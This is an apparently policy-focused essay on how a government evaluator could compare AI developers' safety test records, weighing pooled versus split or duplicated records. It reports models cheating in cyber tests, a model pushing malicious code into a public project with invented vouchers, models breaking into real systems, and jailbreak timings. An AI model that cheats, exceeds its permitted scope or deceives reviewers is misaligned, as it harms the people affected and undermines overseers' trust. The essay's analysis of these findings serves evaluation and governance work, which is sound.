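An evaluator that finds the same fault in all five companies' models should suspect a shared cause. The companies may have trained on the same bad data, copied the same technique or built on the same software. The evaluator should then warn all five and look for the source, rather than go only to the company concerned, as it would with an isolated fault.

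The figure of 1 in 100,000 is the chance of seeing this pattern if the causes are independent, which is different from the chance that they are independent. To estimate the second, the evaluator also needs a view of how likely a shared cause was before the tests. If it thought there was a 1% chance of a cause that would affect all five developers, then after finding the fault at all five it should put the odds at about 1,000 to 1 in favour of a shared cause (0.01 against 0.99 × 0.00001). If it had tested only two developers and found the fault at both, the odds would be about even (0.01 against 0.99 × 0.01).

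The argument works only for fairly rare faults. If each company had a 90% chance of having the fault, all five would have it 59% of the time by coincidence. AISI has found a universal jailbreak, one that works across many kinds of harmful request, in every system it has tested. This probably means that nobody yet knows how to build safeguards that withstand expert attack, and it is weak evidence for any more specific cause.

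Cheating in tests is a better case to study, because AISI measured how often it happens. In the cyber tests reported in AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations*, a model searches a simulated system for a hidden string of characters. AISI counted it as cheating when a model attacked anything outside the permitted scope or took an action the rules prohibited. Nobody had prompted the models to cheat. A second AI model read each run and flagged violations, and AISI checked this monitor against examples its staff had found by hand. The monitor can still miss cases, so AISI treats its figures as lower bounds.

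All five models cheated in some runs. Constantin (2026), in *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated*, gives the rates, which come from 475 runs of each model:

| Model | Developer | Runs with attempted cheating |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | OpenAI | 14.1% |
| GPT-5.5 | OpenAI | 11.4% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | OpenAI | 12.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | Anthropic | 9.1% |
| Claude Mythos Preview | Anthropic | 7.8% |

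Five models from two companies are much closer to two independent cases than to five, because a company reuses its methods from one model to the next. The study therefore can't establish whether cheating has an industry-wide cause. It is more informative about the difference between the two companies. Every OpenAI model cheated more often than either Anthropic model, and AISI found no clear tendency for more capable models to cheat more or less. AISI concluded that a developer's training methods have a good deal of influence on cheating. Someone who saw only the OpenAI figures would have seen three similar rates and no sign that a lower one was possible.

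Some of the difference may arise because the monitor had less reasoning to read for some models than for others. AISI lacked full access to the written reasoning of GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5, and Opus 4.7 rarely wrote down its reasoning for the action that broke the rules. Asking the models didn't resolve this, since they described their own cheating as wrong less than half the time.

Outsiders could have run much of this study on public models using their own tests. They couldn't have included the unreleased Mythos Preview, and they would have needed the companies' help to read the raw reasoning.

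A week after AISI published these results, its own testing produced a more alarming case. To compare two simulated networks, staff had run seven models on them a total of 122 times, with internet access on and the developers' cyber classifiers off. In ten runs, according to AISI's *Incident Report* (2026), a model took unsanctioned action against real people or organisations. In the worst instance, a model tried to get malicious code into a public software project and invented people to vouch for the code. A human reviewer rejected the code, and AISI has found no resulting harm.

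AISI counted 19 such actions. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of them, in nine of its 43 runs, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took two, in one of its 35 runs. The difference doesn't by itself show that one company was at fault, because the runs were not independent. One agent left accounts and instructions online that later agents found and used. AISI had also made a mistake in some of the task instructions that led the models to believe they couldn't succeed without going beyond the rules. When several companies' models misbehave in the same test, an evaluator first has to rule out the test itself as the cause. AISI didn't think its mistake was the full explanation, since some runs went wrong even with proper instructions.

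Then, in September, AISI reported that OpenAI's newer GPT-6 Astra carried out unsanctioned attacks of this kind in simulations more often than earlier OpenAI models had. In July the fault had seemed to be mostly Anthropic's, but now it looked like one that other companies would also have to deal with. A tester that worked only with OpenAI would have seen just a single odd run in July, and might reasonably have dismissed it.

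The July finding needed privileged access, because customers can't switch off a developer's classifiers, but outsiders could still see the broad pattern. On the day AISI disclosed the incident, a second testing organisation reported more cases in which the two companies' models had targeted outside systems, according to Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026).

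### Finding the weakest safeguards

A developer can hire experts to attack its safeguards and record how long they take to get through. If they need two hours, the developer still doesn't know whether that is good, because it depends on how long other developers' safeguards hold up. Other developers rarely publish comparable figures.

In its trends report, AISI describes two tests, six months apart, in which its experts looked for a universal jailbreak that would make a leading model answer prohibited biology questions. In the first test, they found one in ten minutes using a publicly known weakness. The second took more than seven hours, and they had to invent a new attack. AISI puts the difference at about 40 times.

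This is often the most quoted number in the report, but it is easy to misread because AISI doesn't name the models or say whether the same company made both. The second model was also newer, so the gap could reflect six months of progress as much as any difference between firms. A second comparison partly addresses this problem. AISI attacked the biological-misuse safeguards of two recent models from different companies and again needed very different amounts of expert time. Some of the newest systems fell to basic jailbreaks that anyone could look up, while others held out for many hours against specialists.

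A government also can't infer which companies are behind on safeguards from how capable their models are. AISI compared models' scores on a difficult science test with how well they resisted attacks in a public competition. Differences in score accounted for less than 10% of the variation in resistance (R² = 0.097). AISI's explanation is that safeguards depend mostly on how much effort a company puts into them and which of its models it chooses to protect.

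If that is right, comparison has a practical use beyond embarrassing companies. When a company with weak safeguards tells a government that nobody could do better, an evaluator that has spent seven hours failing to break a rival's model knows that somebody has, at least for that kind of request. AISI found much larger gaps in some areas than in others. Companies defend hardest against biological misuse, and the same model may break quickly on another subject. A single ranking of safeguards would hide this, so an evaluator should compare companies separately for each kind of misuse.

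Much of this work doesn't need special access. Anyone with an account can measure how long it takes to attack a public model, and the competition data came from outside attackers. Special access helps with the harder task of judging whether a jailbreak matters. AISI checks whether a jailbroken model answers about as accurately as a similarly capable model with no safeguards, and for the strongest models only the developer can supply such a model. AISI has also begun attacking the monitors that companies use to watch AI inside their own operations, which customers never use. The trends report combines results from both kinds of access. Some come from unreleased models or from versions with different safeguards, and AISI does not disclose how many developers the report covers.

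### Checking a developer's claim about its rival

*Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors* (Williams, Dreksler and colleagues, 2025) found that at least six of the thirteen organisations with published safety frameworks considered risk relative to competitors' models in some way, including Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and Amazon. The reasoning is that if a rival has already released an equally dangerous model with weak safeguards, a company that keeps its own safeguards strict may lose customers without making the world much safer.

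OpenAI has the clearest version. In April 2025, it added a section to its *Preparedness Framework* on "marginal risk", the extra risk its model would create given what is already available. If another frontier developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, OpenAI may adjust its own requirements. *Updating our Preparedness Framework* requires OpenAI to first confirm rigorously that the risks have really changed. OpenAI must also publicly acknowledge the adjustment, judge that it doesn't meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, and keep its safeguards more protective than the other developer's.

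These are sensible conditions, but OpenAI itself would decide whether it had met them. According to Williams and colleagues, the company has to establish first that the rival's model has crossed a dangerous level of capability, then that the rival lacks equivalent safeguards, and finally that relaxing its own safeguards wouldn't meaningfully raise the total risk. If it overestimates the rival's model or underestimates the rival's safeguards, it will wrongly conclude that it may relax its own, which would save it money.

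A company can learn something by attacking the public version of a rival's model, and OpenAI and Anthropic have tested each other's models by agreement. But if a rival's model gives testers no useful help with a dangerous task, they can't tell whether it is incapable or capable and well protected. To find out, they would need a copy with the safeguards off, which the rival has strong reasons to refuse.

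A government evaluator may have such copies from both companies. It can test each model without safeguards to compare capability, then attack each with safeguards on to compare protection. It can also test the weaker safeguards that the first company proposes to use. Nobody else can run all of these tests. The last of the three steps would still be difficult, because total risk also depends on how many people use each model and whether someone could combine two models to do what neither can alone. Testing models one at a time tells an evaluator little about either factor.

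Seeing every developer also helps with risk that builds up gradually. Williams and colleagues worry that companies will each accept a small increase in risk and that the increases will add up. Suppose one company accepts 10% more risk, and four others in turn each accept 10% more than the company before, citing it as justification. The fifth ends up 61% above the starting point, though no single step looked large. OpenAI's promise to stay more protective than its rival would interrupt this sequence if OpenAI kept it and judged the rival correctly. An evaluator with all five companies' records could see the increases accumulating.

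Google DeepMind's September 2025 framework allowed lower security levels for models that were not meaningfully more capable than public models with weaker security. In April, the company replaced that version with its *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), which changed the wording. *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1* (2026), an analysis of the new version, describes its stronger security standard as an improvement but finds that the framework still relies on the company's internal judgement, with limited accountability to outsiders.

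Anthropic has changed more. From October 2024 its policy let it lower safeguards if a competitor had passed, or was about to pass, one of its danger thresholds without equivalent protections. It rewrote the policy in February 2026, and the current text, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), took effect on 8 July. Anthropic no longer promises to reach an acceptable level of safety whatever its competitors do. It makes some firm plans of its own, recommends a stricter standard for the whole industry, and commits itself to parts of that standard only in certain situations:

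| Situation | What Anthropic commits to do |
|---|---|
| It has, or will soon have, a "highly capable" model, and clear evidence shows that no competitor will soon have one | Delay development and release until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead |
| Strong evidence shows that every competitor with such a model can make that argument | Match or exceed those competitors' overall reduction of risk, and delay if necessary until it does |
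| Strong evidence shows that a competitor has a significantly better protection, which Anthropic could adopt at similar or lower cost | Make a significant effort to match it, though not necessarily delay |

"Highly capable" here means roughly that a model could replace Anthropic's whole research staff at a competitive cost, or that AI is dramatically speeding up AI progress. The commitments don't stop the company from pausing in other circumstances.

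All three situations depend on facts about competitors, and Anthropic admits that it will often lack the information to tell whether one applies and will have to use its judgement. A company can therefore avoid acting on its commitments without breaking them, because it never gets the strong evidence that would bring them into force. An evaluator that tests every developer could supply part of that evidence, or at least tell a government that the condition has been met. This may be the strongest argument for pooling, because evidence about Anthropic's rivals could oblige it to do more, whereas a check on OpenAI's clause would stop a company from relaxing when it shouldn't.

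On 30 November 2026 Anthropic said it had paused the general release of new advanced models so that safety and security measures could keep up (Eadicicco, 2026, *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*). *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), by the company's chief executive, argues that with so many actors able to build powerful AI, the size of the risk depends on how each of them goes about it. A company that holds back has an obvious interest in knowing what its rivals have not yet released, which those rivals have good reason to keep secret. As companies keep more models off the market, anyone without privileged access can compare less.

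### How fast the whole field is moving

Each developer has a detailed record of its own progress, but the frontier is the best result any company has achieved by a given date. It can advance even when one company's results don't improve. AISI's trends report tracks the best model so far among all the models it tested.

AISI measured the length of the cyber tasks that leading models could complete half the time, based on how long a human expert would need. That length rose from under ten minutes in early 2023 to more than an hour by mid-2025, doubling about every eight months. AISI also tested skills a model would need to copy itself across the internet. The best success rate on those tests rose from under 5% in 2023 to more than 60% two years later, but AISI warned that the tests are simplified and that models would probably not succeed in real conditions.

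In February 2026 AISI cut its estimate of the doubling time for cyber tasks from eight months to 4.7, using a stricter standard of 80% reliability and counting from late 2024. Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then beat that trend as well, according to Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections* (2026). Doubling every eight months means 2.8-fold growth in a year, while doubling every 4.7 months means almost six-fold growth, so a government that planned its defences around the older estimate would be badly late if the newer one held.

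A government can measure this trend without privileged access. AISI borrowed its method from METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models and has published similar trends. Pre-deployment access lets an evaluator measure new models sooner, and testing with safeguards off keeps refusals from lowering scores. Testing consistently over the years is probably more valuable than either. AISI has found that letting models use more computing changes how fast the most capable models appear to improve, so a trend that combines different testers' figures may partly reflect changes in how much computing they allowed.

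The evaluator can also measure how far openly released models trail private ones. In the trends report, AISI used other organisations' data and estimated a gap of four to eight months. It measured the gap itself for *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* (2026). Staff gave the models 70 cyber tasks, with five attempts at each. The tasks ranged from ones a technically minded beginner could solve to ones that need ten years' experience. Staff also ran the models ten times on a simulated 32-step attack on a company network, which would take an expert about 20 hours.

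Z.ai's GLM-5.2 did about as well on the tasks as the best private models released four months before it. On the simulated network it got about as far as Claude Opus 4.5, which was almost seven months older. DeepSeek's V4-Pro was about five months behind on the tasks and did worse on the network. AISI estimated an overall lag of four to seven months, compared with six to ten months for open models released between January and September 2025. AISI put less weight on the network results because it has fewer simulated networks than tasks.

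The comparison includes models from Z.ai, DeepSeek, Anthropic and OpenAI. All the models AISI compared were public, so a well-funded outsider with good tests could have done something similar. The study is therefore much stronger evidence for a common test than for pooling secrets.

A joint British and American assessment later that month depended more on access. CAISI (2026) and AISI compared Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, with the leading American models, whose safeguards were switched off. K3 reached step 17 of the same simulated attack on average, while the best American models averaged 28.5 and GLM-5.2 reached 11. On a public test built from 41 flaws in the software behind the Chrome browser, K3 never achieved the most serious kind of break-in, while the best American models achieved it on an average of 20 flaws.

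With the safeguards on, American models might have refused many of these tasks, which would have made K3 appear closer to the frontier than it was. The evaluators published the American figures as an average and did not name the models, so readers learned how far behind K3 was but not which American company was ahead.

### Earlier warning for governments

Each of these measurements can give a government time to prepare. If a private model shows a new cyber-attack ability, and open models trail by four to seven months, officials know roughly when people may be able to get that ability without safeguards. Banks, hospitals and software companies can use that time to fix their systems. AISI warned in June 2026 that open models could soon match the cyber abilities of Mythos and a specialised version of GPT-5.5, according to MLex's *Cyber risks sharpen as open-source AI closes gap with frontier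 models*.

An evaluator that tests several developers' models can also better judge whether other companies are likely to match a jump in ability. In April 2026 AISI found that Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 had made some of the largest jumps in cyber ability since it began testing. A single jump might have come from a method that one company could keep to itself for a while, but two in the same month from competing companies suggested that others would soon follow. The finding contributed to international warnings about cyber risk.

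The assessment of Kimi K3 shows how quickly evaluators can compare a new model with its rivals when they have already put those rivals through the same exercises. Moonshot made the model available on 16 July and planned to release its weights by 27 July. AISI and CAISI published their findings on 23 July, while defenders still had a few days before anyone could download a copy. The evaluators had run only some of their tests and called the results preliminary.

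Independent evaluators used to have about five weeks with a model before its launch and now sometimes have as little as five days, according to a tester quoted in Axios' *AI's alarming new skill* (2026). Open models lag by at least four months, so testing at launch already gives a government that much warning. Five weeks of earlier access adds about a quarter to the warning and five days adds very little, so for this purpose a government would lose little by waiting until launch day.

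It would lose much more when a company keeps a model private, as Anthropic did with Mythos, because there is no launch day to wait for. It would also lose much more when the danger lies in the product itself, such as a safeguard that a simple jailbreak can defeat, because the flaw has to be found before release if it is to be fixed before customers use the product. Five days is not long to test a model in either situation. AISI spent two weeks improving the scaffold for a single model, and it has warned that pressure to work quickly may leave evaluators without time to check whether a model cheated.

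## The case for splitting or limiting the comparison

Anyone who stole a record that lets a government compare five companies could make the same comparison. And if only one evaluator holds the record, others would struggle to correct its mistakes. A government could divide the record among several bodies, give several bodies their own copies, leave the work to private testers or the developers themselves, or keep less of the record. These remedies guard against different dangers, and some reduce one danger but increase another.

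### The dangers of a single holder

If one evaluator holds jailbreaks, safeguard details and release plans for five companies, a foreign intelligence service may need only one break-in to steal them all. Otherwise it would have to break into five companies, each with its own security staff. It would also get the evaluator's comparison of the companies, which none of them has in its own files and which includes the weaknesses they share.

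A single evaluator also repeats its mistakes with every company it tests. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that when models acted against real people and organisations during AISI's cyber testing, internet access was standard in those tests at the time, and that AISI has since ended the practice. Private testers can go wrong in the same way. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) traces four other incidents, in which Claude models broke into real outside systems during cyber tests, to tests built by a single evaluation partner. The instructions told Claude that it was in a simulation without internet access, but a misconfiguration had connected it to the open internet. A second tester with a different set-up might have avoided this mistake.

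Errors in the comparison are particularly hard to catch from outside, so the evaluator's own staff are best placed to find them. A company told that its safeguards are worse than its rivals' can dispute the result for its own model, but it can't read the rivals' transcripts to see whether the evaluator attacked their models equally hard. Academics can't rerun secret tests on unreleased models.

The evaluator also has power over the companies. A developer with a launch date needs the evaluator to work quickly, judge fairly and keep what it learns confidential. If there is only one evaluator, a developer that feels badly treated can't take its model elsewhere, and it may decide that complaining is too risky. This worry is mainly about the future, because testing is still voluntary. Ruberry (2026), in *Anthropic skirts UK safety review amid rising AI transparency concerns*, reported in September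 that Anthropic had declined to submit its latest model to AISI, which a company afraid of AISI would be unlikely to do. The worry would be much more serious if a law made a good test result a condition of release.

### Splitting and duplicating

Two quite different arrangements can look like "spreading the record around". Under splitting, each of five bodies holds one developer's secrets. Under duplicating, each of the five holds everything. Assume that every body has a 2% chance of a serious breach each year, independently of the others. The chance that at least one of five bodies suffers a breach is then:

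*1 − 0.98⁵ = 9.6%*

| Arrangement | Yearly chance of at least one breach | Developers exposed by one breach | Average developers exposed per year | Yearly chance for any one developer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One body holds everything | 2.0% | Five | 0.10 | 2.0% |
| Five bodies hold one developer each | 9.6% | One | 0.10 | 2.0% |
| Five bodies each hold everything | 9.6% | Five | 0.48 | 9.6% |

Splitting the work among five bodies cuts the chance that all five developers' secrets will leak in the same year from 2% to about 1 in 300 million. But breaches happen about five times as often, so the average loss stays the same and an individual developer is no safer. Over ten years, the chance of at least one breach is 18% with one body and 64% with five.

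Splitting is therefore safer only if losing five developers' secrets at once is more than five times as bad as losing one developer's. For some harms it probably is. If one company's safeguard design leaks, customers can move to a rival while the company rebuilds, but if all five leak, customers have no unaffected rival to move to. A state that wants to know which American company is ahead, and in what, also gains far more from all five companies' secrets than from any one company's.

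Splitting the comparison protects well against rivals and spies who want the full picture, but poorly against anyone who needs to defeat only one model's safeguards. Someone who wants help making a pathogen may find one company's jailbreaks nearly as useful as five companies' jailbreaks, and splitting raises his chance of getting at least one company's jailbreaks from 2% to 9.6%.

Assuming an equal 2% risk is also generous to the single body, because a pooled record may attract more attackers. If that raised the single body's risk to 4% while the five small bodies stayed at 2%, splitting would halve the average loss. But five small bodies may have worse security than one large one. If dividing the security budget raised each small body's risk to 5% while the single body stayed at 2%, splitting would make the average loss two and a half times as large. And if all five rented computers from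 the same supplier, one break-in there might still expose everything.

Splitting does nothing to catch errors, because each model still has only one tester. Duplicating does. Say that each evaluator misses a dangerous fault 20% of the time:

| Bodies that hold everything | Yearly chance of a breach | All miss the fault, if misses are independent | All miss the fault, if half the misses are shared |
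|---|---|---|---|
| One | 2.0% | 20% | 20% |
| Two | 4.0% | 4% | 11.1% |
| Three | 5.9% | 0.8% | 10.1% |
| Five | 9.6% | 0.03% | 10.0% |

The last column assumes that 10% of dangerous faults would escape every evaluator because they all use the same methods. The 2% and 20% are illustrative, but the pattern doesn't depend much on them. A second evaluator brings most of the benefit, while a fifth adds breach risk and catches almost no additional faults. Two evaluators with different methods will usually catch more faults than five that share one method, and they are less likely to lose the secrets.

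### Several government evaluators

Governments have already created many evaluators. Marta Granados Hernández, writing for CEPA, a think tank on US-European relations, counts ten founding members of the international network of safety institutes launched in 2024. Germany, Brazil, Israel and China have since set up institutes. Governments don't want to depend on companies' claims about themselves or on classified American assessments, and their institutes can use national security information that developers lack.

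Herbie Bradley, who helped set up AISI, told her that he doubts any single outside evaluator could set global standards. She worries that companies will face overlapping tests and conflicting standards. If a developer must brief ten institutes before a launch, its secrets could also leak from any of them.

In practice only AISI and CAISSI have come close to duplicating each other, since Anthropic and OpenAI have worked with both on their safeguards. That resembles the two-body row of the table, although neither institute holds everything. The arrangement proved fragile in September 2026, when the White House asked the companies to withhold new models from AISI. Britain then lost the means to check American results when an independent check would have been most useful. The two institutes' joint assessment of Kimi K3 doesn't show whether they check each other either, because readers of a joint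 publication can't tell whether the two disagreed along the way.

Governments could instead split the work, but dividing it by nationality would achieve little. All five developers with CAISI agreements belong to American companies, so the American evaluator would get all of them and would be tempted to go easy on national champions. Dividing the work by subject would be better. One institute could test every developer's models for cyber-attack skills while another tested them all for biological misuse. Each could still compare the companies on its own subject, and a breach at one institute would expose only its part of the record. Granados Hernández observes that different risks require different expertise. However, nobody would easily notice if a company had strengthened its biological safeguards and neglected the rest.

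Governments can also check one another's methods without sharing secrets. AISI publishes methods and findings through Inspect, its open-source testing platform, so another institute can look for flaws in the tools without seeing any developer's results. This won't reveal mistakes in unpublished tests. And if every institute adopts Inspect uncritically, their tests will all share its flaws.

### Private evaluators

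Private evaluators could take over some of the work from governments. In *Public vs Private Bodies* (2024), Stein and colleagues draw on nine auditing regimes in high-risk industries to recommend that public bodies take a direct part in safety-critical evaluations, especially those in which the tester sees some or all of a model's inner workings. They base this on the level of risk, the sensitivity of the information and the high cost of verifying what AI companies say. A private market under public oversight could more efficiently handle audits of companies' governance and security, along with tests that need only a model's answers.

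That division would let the fewest organizations hold the most dangerous secrets. But Anthropic has since done nearly the opposite. In October 2026 it gave a team from METR, the non-profit evaluator, access similar to what its own employees have. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) also names SecureBio and the consulting firm Accenture as evaluators. The company argues it can't publish everything relevant to safety, because some of it would help malicious actors or competitors, so it lets outsiders see the material and report their conclusions.

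METR's reviews of Anthropic are the best evidence so far of what a private evaluator can do. METR (2026) found in May that the section of Anthropic's February risk report on the danger of AI automating AI research did not support its conclusion. METR then published a second version of its review to cover changes it expected Anthropic to make.

Writing for METR, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) examined Anthropic's next report in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Their best guess was that Anthropic was right to call the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned models low as of July. They based this mainly on the models' limited abilities, and less on the company's safeguards and training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". Examples missing from the public version also led them to think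 Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

The review was lightweight, and the reviewers worked only from Anthropic's internal report. Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted the review but did neither, and the reviewers changed none of their conclusions during the publication process.

METR had much better terms for its next project, which was to find out how much AI is speeding up Anthropic's own research. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026), six METR employees worked in Anthropic's offices, on its equipment and with access similar to that of its own risk assessors. Anthropic could not veto their findings, but it could require redactions within categories agreed in advance, and it decided what fell into those categories.

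METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) explains that METR could freely share its highest-level conclusions about risk, but that Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic said it was removing confidential information that could speed up other developers. METR had kept the right to disclose that redactions had happened and whether its findings depended on them, and it published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. Readers had particular reason to want to see the redacted evidence because much of it was open to several interpretations.

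Anthropic had the power to veto METR's first review but cut nothing from it. It cut a great deal from METR's later assessment, which it could not veto, probably because METR had learned far more the second time. A private evaluator with deeper access will have better evidence but less freedom to share it, so the public has to trust the evaluator more.

The private version of Anthropic's August report gives a small example of what outsiders miss. The public version stated that AI was making the company's research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, reports that the private version put the central estimate just below 2 and stated that this was more likely too high than too low, but that a true factor above 2 was still plausible. METR calculated that one indicator implied 1.97 and suggested that "roughly two" would have told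 readers more. METR's separate *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that catastrophic risk from the July models was low, but stated that they had plausibly already crossed the company's early-warning threshold.

British MPs then asked for the full assessment. White (2026), in *METR's Report on Artificial Intelligence Research and Development at Anthropic*, refused on Anthropic's behalf on 4 December. She broadly agreed with METR's conclusions, including that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks at about twice its earlier rate, and accepted that the redactions make METR's work hard for others to verify. Byrne (2026), who chairs the committee, replied the same day that a reason not to publish something does not justify withholding it from a parliamentary committee, and asked for a confidential copy by 11 December.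 So far no public body has been able to use the full evidence to check METR's assessment of Anthropic.

In *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, Gyges (2026) argues that it is not. METR acknowledges that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies. It has about 35 employees, while Anthropic has thousands. It takes no cash from AI companies but accepts free use of their models, which is worth a lot of money. It also received $10 million from a RAND programme financed by Coefficient Giving, a grant-maker whose main funders have invested in Anthropic, though Gyges concedes that he can't prove the money was always meant for METR. He gives the least weight to Anthropic's ability to end METR's access to its models at any time.

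METR has been willing to contradict Anthropic in public, which is evidence that its staff aren't too friendly with the company to criticise it. The objections about METR's size and authority are harder to answer, though AISI also tests models only when developers agree. Under Anthropic's own criteria, evaluators shouldn't hold shares in the company they evaluate or depend on it financially or operationally, and free use of the company's models may conflict with that.

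Accreditation could help stop developers from setting the terms of their own tests. A public body could license private evaluators, check them for conflicts of interest and decide what a developer may redact. It could also require common methods. Irene Solaiman, policy chief at Hugging Face, has pointed out that inconsistent methods make results hard to compare. Hugging Face hosts AI models and is in early talks with Anthropic about evaluation work. Anthropic has promised a proposal by 15 December on how governments could support evaluators inside companies, including their funding, access and independence.

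Private evaluation splits the record only if developers choose different evaluators. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has proposed that every frontier company embed a team such as METR's. If they all chose METR, a non-profit of 35 people would hold the comparison that critics don't want a government to hold. METR disclosed two security near-misses this year in *Update on Security at METR* (2026), though it believes the attackers reached no sensitive information. Evaluators may reduce this risk by working on a company's own equipment, if the evidence stays on site. But staff who move between companies would still know how their models compare.

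### Developers that test one another

Developers already have the expertise that outside bodies lack, and in 2025 OpenAI and Anthropic used it to test each other's models. They looked for sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear), willingness to support misuse, attempts at self-preservation and abilities that could undermine oversight, among other problems. PYMNTS's *Anthropic and OpenAI Evaluate Safety of Each Other's AI Models* reports that Anthropic judged OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini at least as well aligned as its own models, but found some worrying behaviour in GPT-4o and GPT-4.1, especially around misuse.

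Anthropic's favorable verdict on OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini carries some weight, because praise for a competitor is more believable than praise for oneself. The two companies' tests of each other's models also produced a small comparison across developers. Engadget's *OpenAI and Anthropic conducted safety evaluations of each other's AI systems* reports that Anthropic found some sycophancy in every model it tested except o3.

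But the companies chose what to test and what to publish, and they finished before the launches of GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1, so customers got no such assessment of the models they were about to use. Relations between rivals can also worsen. SQ Magazine notes that Anthropic had recently restricted OpenAI's access to Claude over violations of its terms of service. A company can decline to take part if it fears what a rival will conclude or learn.

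Mutual testing would also become harder to manage as more companies joined. If five companies each tested the other four, they would need 20 sets of tests, and each company would have four competitors holding results on its models. The extra exposure would be small if the tests covered only public models, but testing unreleased models or versions without safeguards would give competitors the secrets each company most wants to keep from them.

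Companies can also share warnings without testing each other. The Frontier Model Forum is an industry-supported non-profit, and its director, Meserole (2026), lists its members as Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. The forum's *FMF Information Sharing* describes an agreement, signed in March 2025, under which members share information about vulnerabilities such as jailbreaks, threats such as attempts to break into models, and dangerous capabilities. The forum's *Progress Update* reports that members have exchanged collections of jailbreaks and improved safety protocols. According to *Frontier Model Forum*, a business blog's account of Bloomberg's reporting, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google were also using the forum in April 2026 to share ways of detecting Chinese attempts to copy their models by training on the models' answers.

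Spreading a warning this way takes little effort, and the recipients can fix the flaw themselves. It is much less useful for comparing companies, because each member decides what to report and has little reason to volunteer that its safeguards are the weakest. xAI, which has an agreement with CAISSI, is not on Meserole's list. The members' agreement is secret, so outsiders can't tell whether anyone enforces it, a complaint made by a participant in the online discussion *The Frontier Model Forum exists in part to solve exactly this problem*. The Frontier Model Forum (2026) has called for clearer legal frameworks and protections to encourage companies to share. It also leaves developers to decide whether to brief governments about new capabilities or early test findings.

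### One evaluator that keeps less

An evaluator can also delete its transcripts sooner. Suppose it tests ten models a year and keeps the transcripts for five years. A thief who breaks in gets the transcripts for 50 models, but with a six-month limit he gets them for only five models. The chance of a breach is still 2%, but the average loss of transcripts falls by 90%, whereas splitting would have left it unchanged. The evaluator can still compare every company.

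The evaluator can easily give up release plans, which lose their value at launch, and detailed descriptions of a company's classifiers, which it rarely needs once it has finished testing them. Scores are worth keeping because they reveal trends over the years and do little harm if stolen once the models are on sale. Jailbreaks are a harder case because they are less useful to a thief after the developer has blocked them, but the evaluator still needs them to check whether the next model has the same weaknesses.

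Transcripts are harder still, because nobody knows in advance which ones will matter. Anthropic first scanned about 141,000 transcripts for cases of Claude breaking into real systems and found three. It had missed a set of transcripts, which it noticed in August only because it was assembling files for METR. That set contained a fourth incident, from January, and a six-month deletion rule would have destroyed the evidence before anyone knew to look for it. Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts, had Claude review 9.2 million of them, and found no other case as serious.

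An evaluator could leave the transcripts with the developer and keep the right to read them again. The evaluator would then hold much less that a thief could steal, and several evaluators could read the same files without each keeping a copy. But the developer would hold the evidence against itself, so the evaluator would need a binding rule against deletion. Without new laws, AISI and CAISI could get such a rule only if the developer agreed.

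## How information held by a regulator leaks

How long an evaluator should keep each part of its record depends on who would steal it and how soon it loses its value. A release date is useless to a rival once the model is on sale, but a private test can stay valuable for years.

| Item | Who would want it | How long it stays harmful |
|---|---|---|
| Ranking of unreleased models | Rival developers, investors, foreign governments | Until launch, or much longer if a company keeps a model private |
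| Unrepaired weaknesses | Criminals, foreign intelligence services | Until the developer fixes them, if it can |
| Private test items | Developers that want higher scores | As long as the evaluator uses the test |
| Safeguard designs | Attackers, rival developers | Until the developer replaces the design |
| Release dates | Rival developers, investors | Until launch |
| Transcripts of models without safeguards | People seeking dangerous instructions, companies that want to copy the model | Indefinitely, if the instructions work |

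The second row alone may be long. AISI has found dozens of vulnerabilities through pre-deployment tests, according to Cavanaugh and Camilleri.

The evaluator's full record can be more useful to a thief than any one company's file, because an attack that works on one model often works on a rival's. Andy Zou and colleagues showed in 2023 that strings of nonsense text designed to bypass the safeguards of openly released models also worked on several commercial ones. A criminal who steals a jailbreak from one company's file has to try it on other companies' models to learn whether it works there, and each attempt may alert a company's monitors. If he steals the evaluator's record instead, it may already show which models are still vulnerable, so he can attack those without testing the rest.

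Release dates and rankings are also more valuable together. An investor who knows that a new model will beat its rivals, and when it will launch, can buy shares in the developer or a partner shortly beforehand. With only one of these facts, the investor would have to guess either whether the model is better or when the market will find out.

*Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI* (Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert, 2026) draws on workshops and interviews with 39 experts to sort the security risks of outside testing into seven categories. Google supported the work, which covers private evaluators but not government regulators. Older regulators have lost secrets through two of these risks, stolen credentials and access that outlasts the job.

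### The New York Fed documents at Goldman Sachs

Rohit Bansal worked for the Federal Reserve for about eight years before joining the investment bank Goldman Sachs in July 2014, according to Business Standard. He advised small and medium-sized banks for Goldman on dealing with their regulators. One client was a bank he had supervised, although the Fed had told him not to work with it until early 2015.

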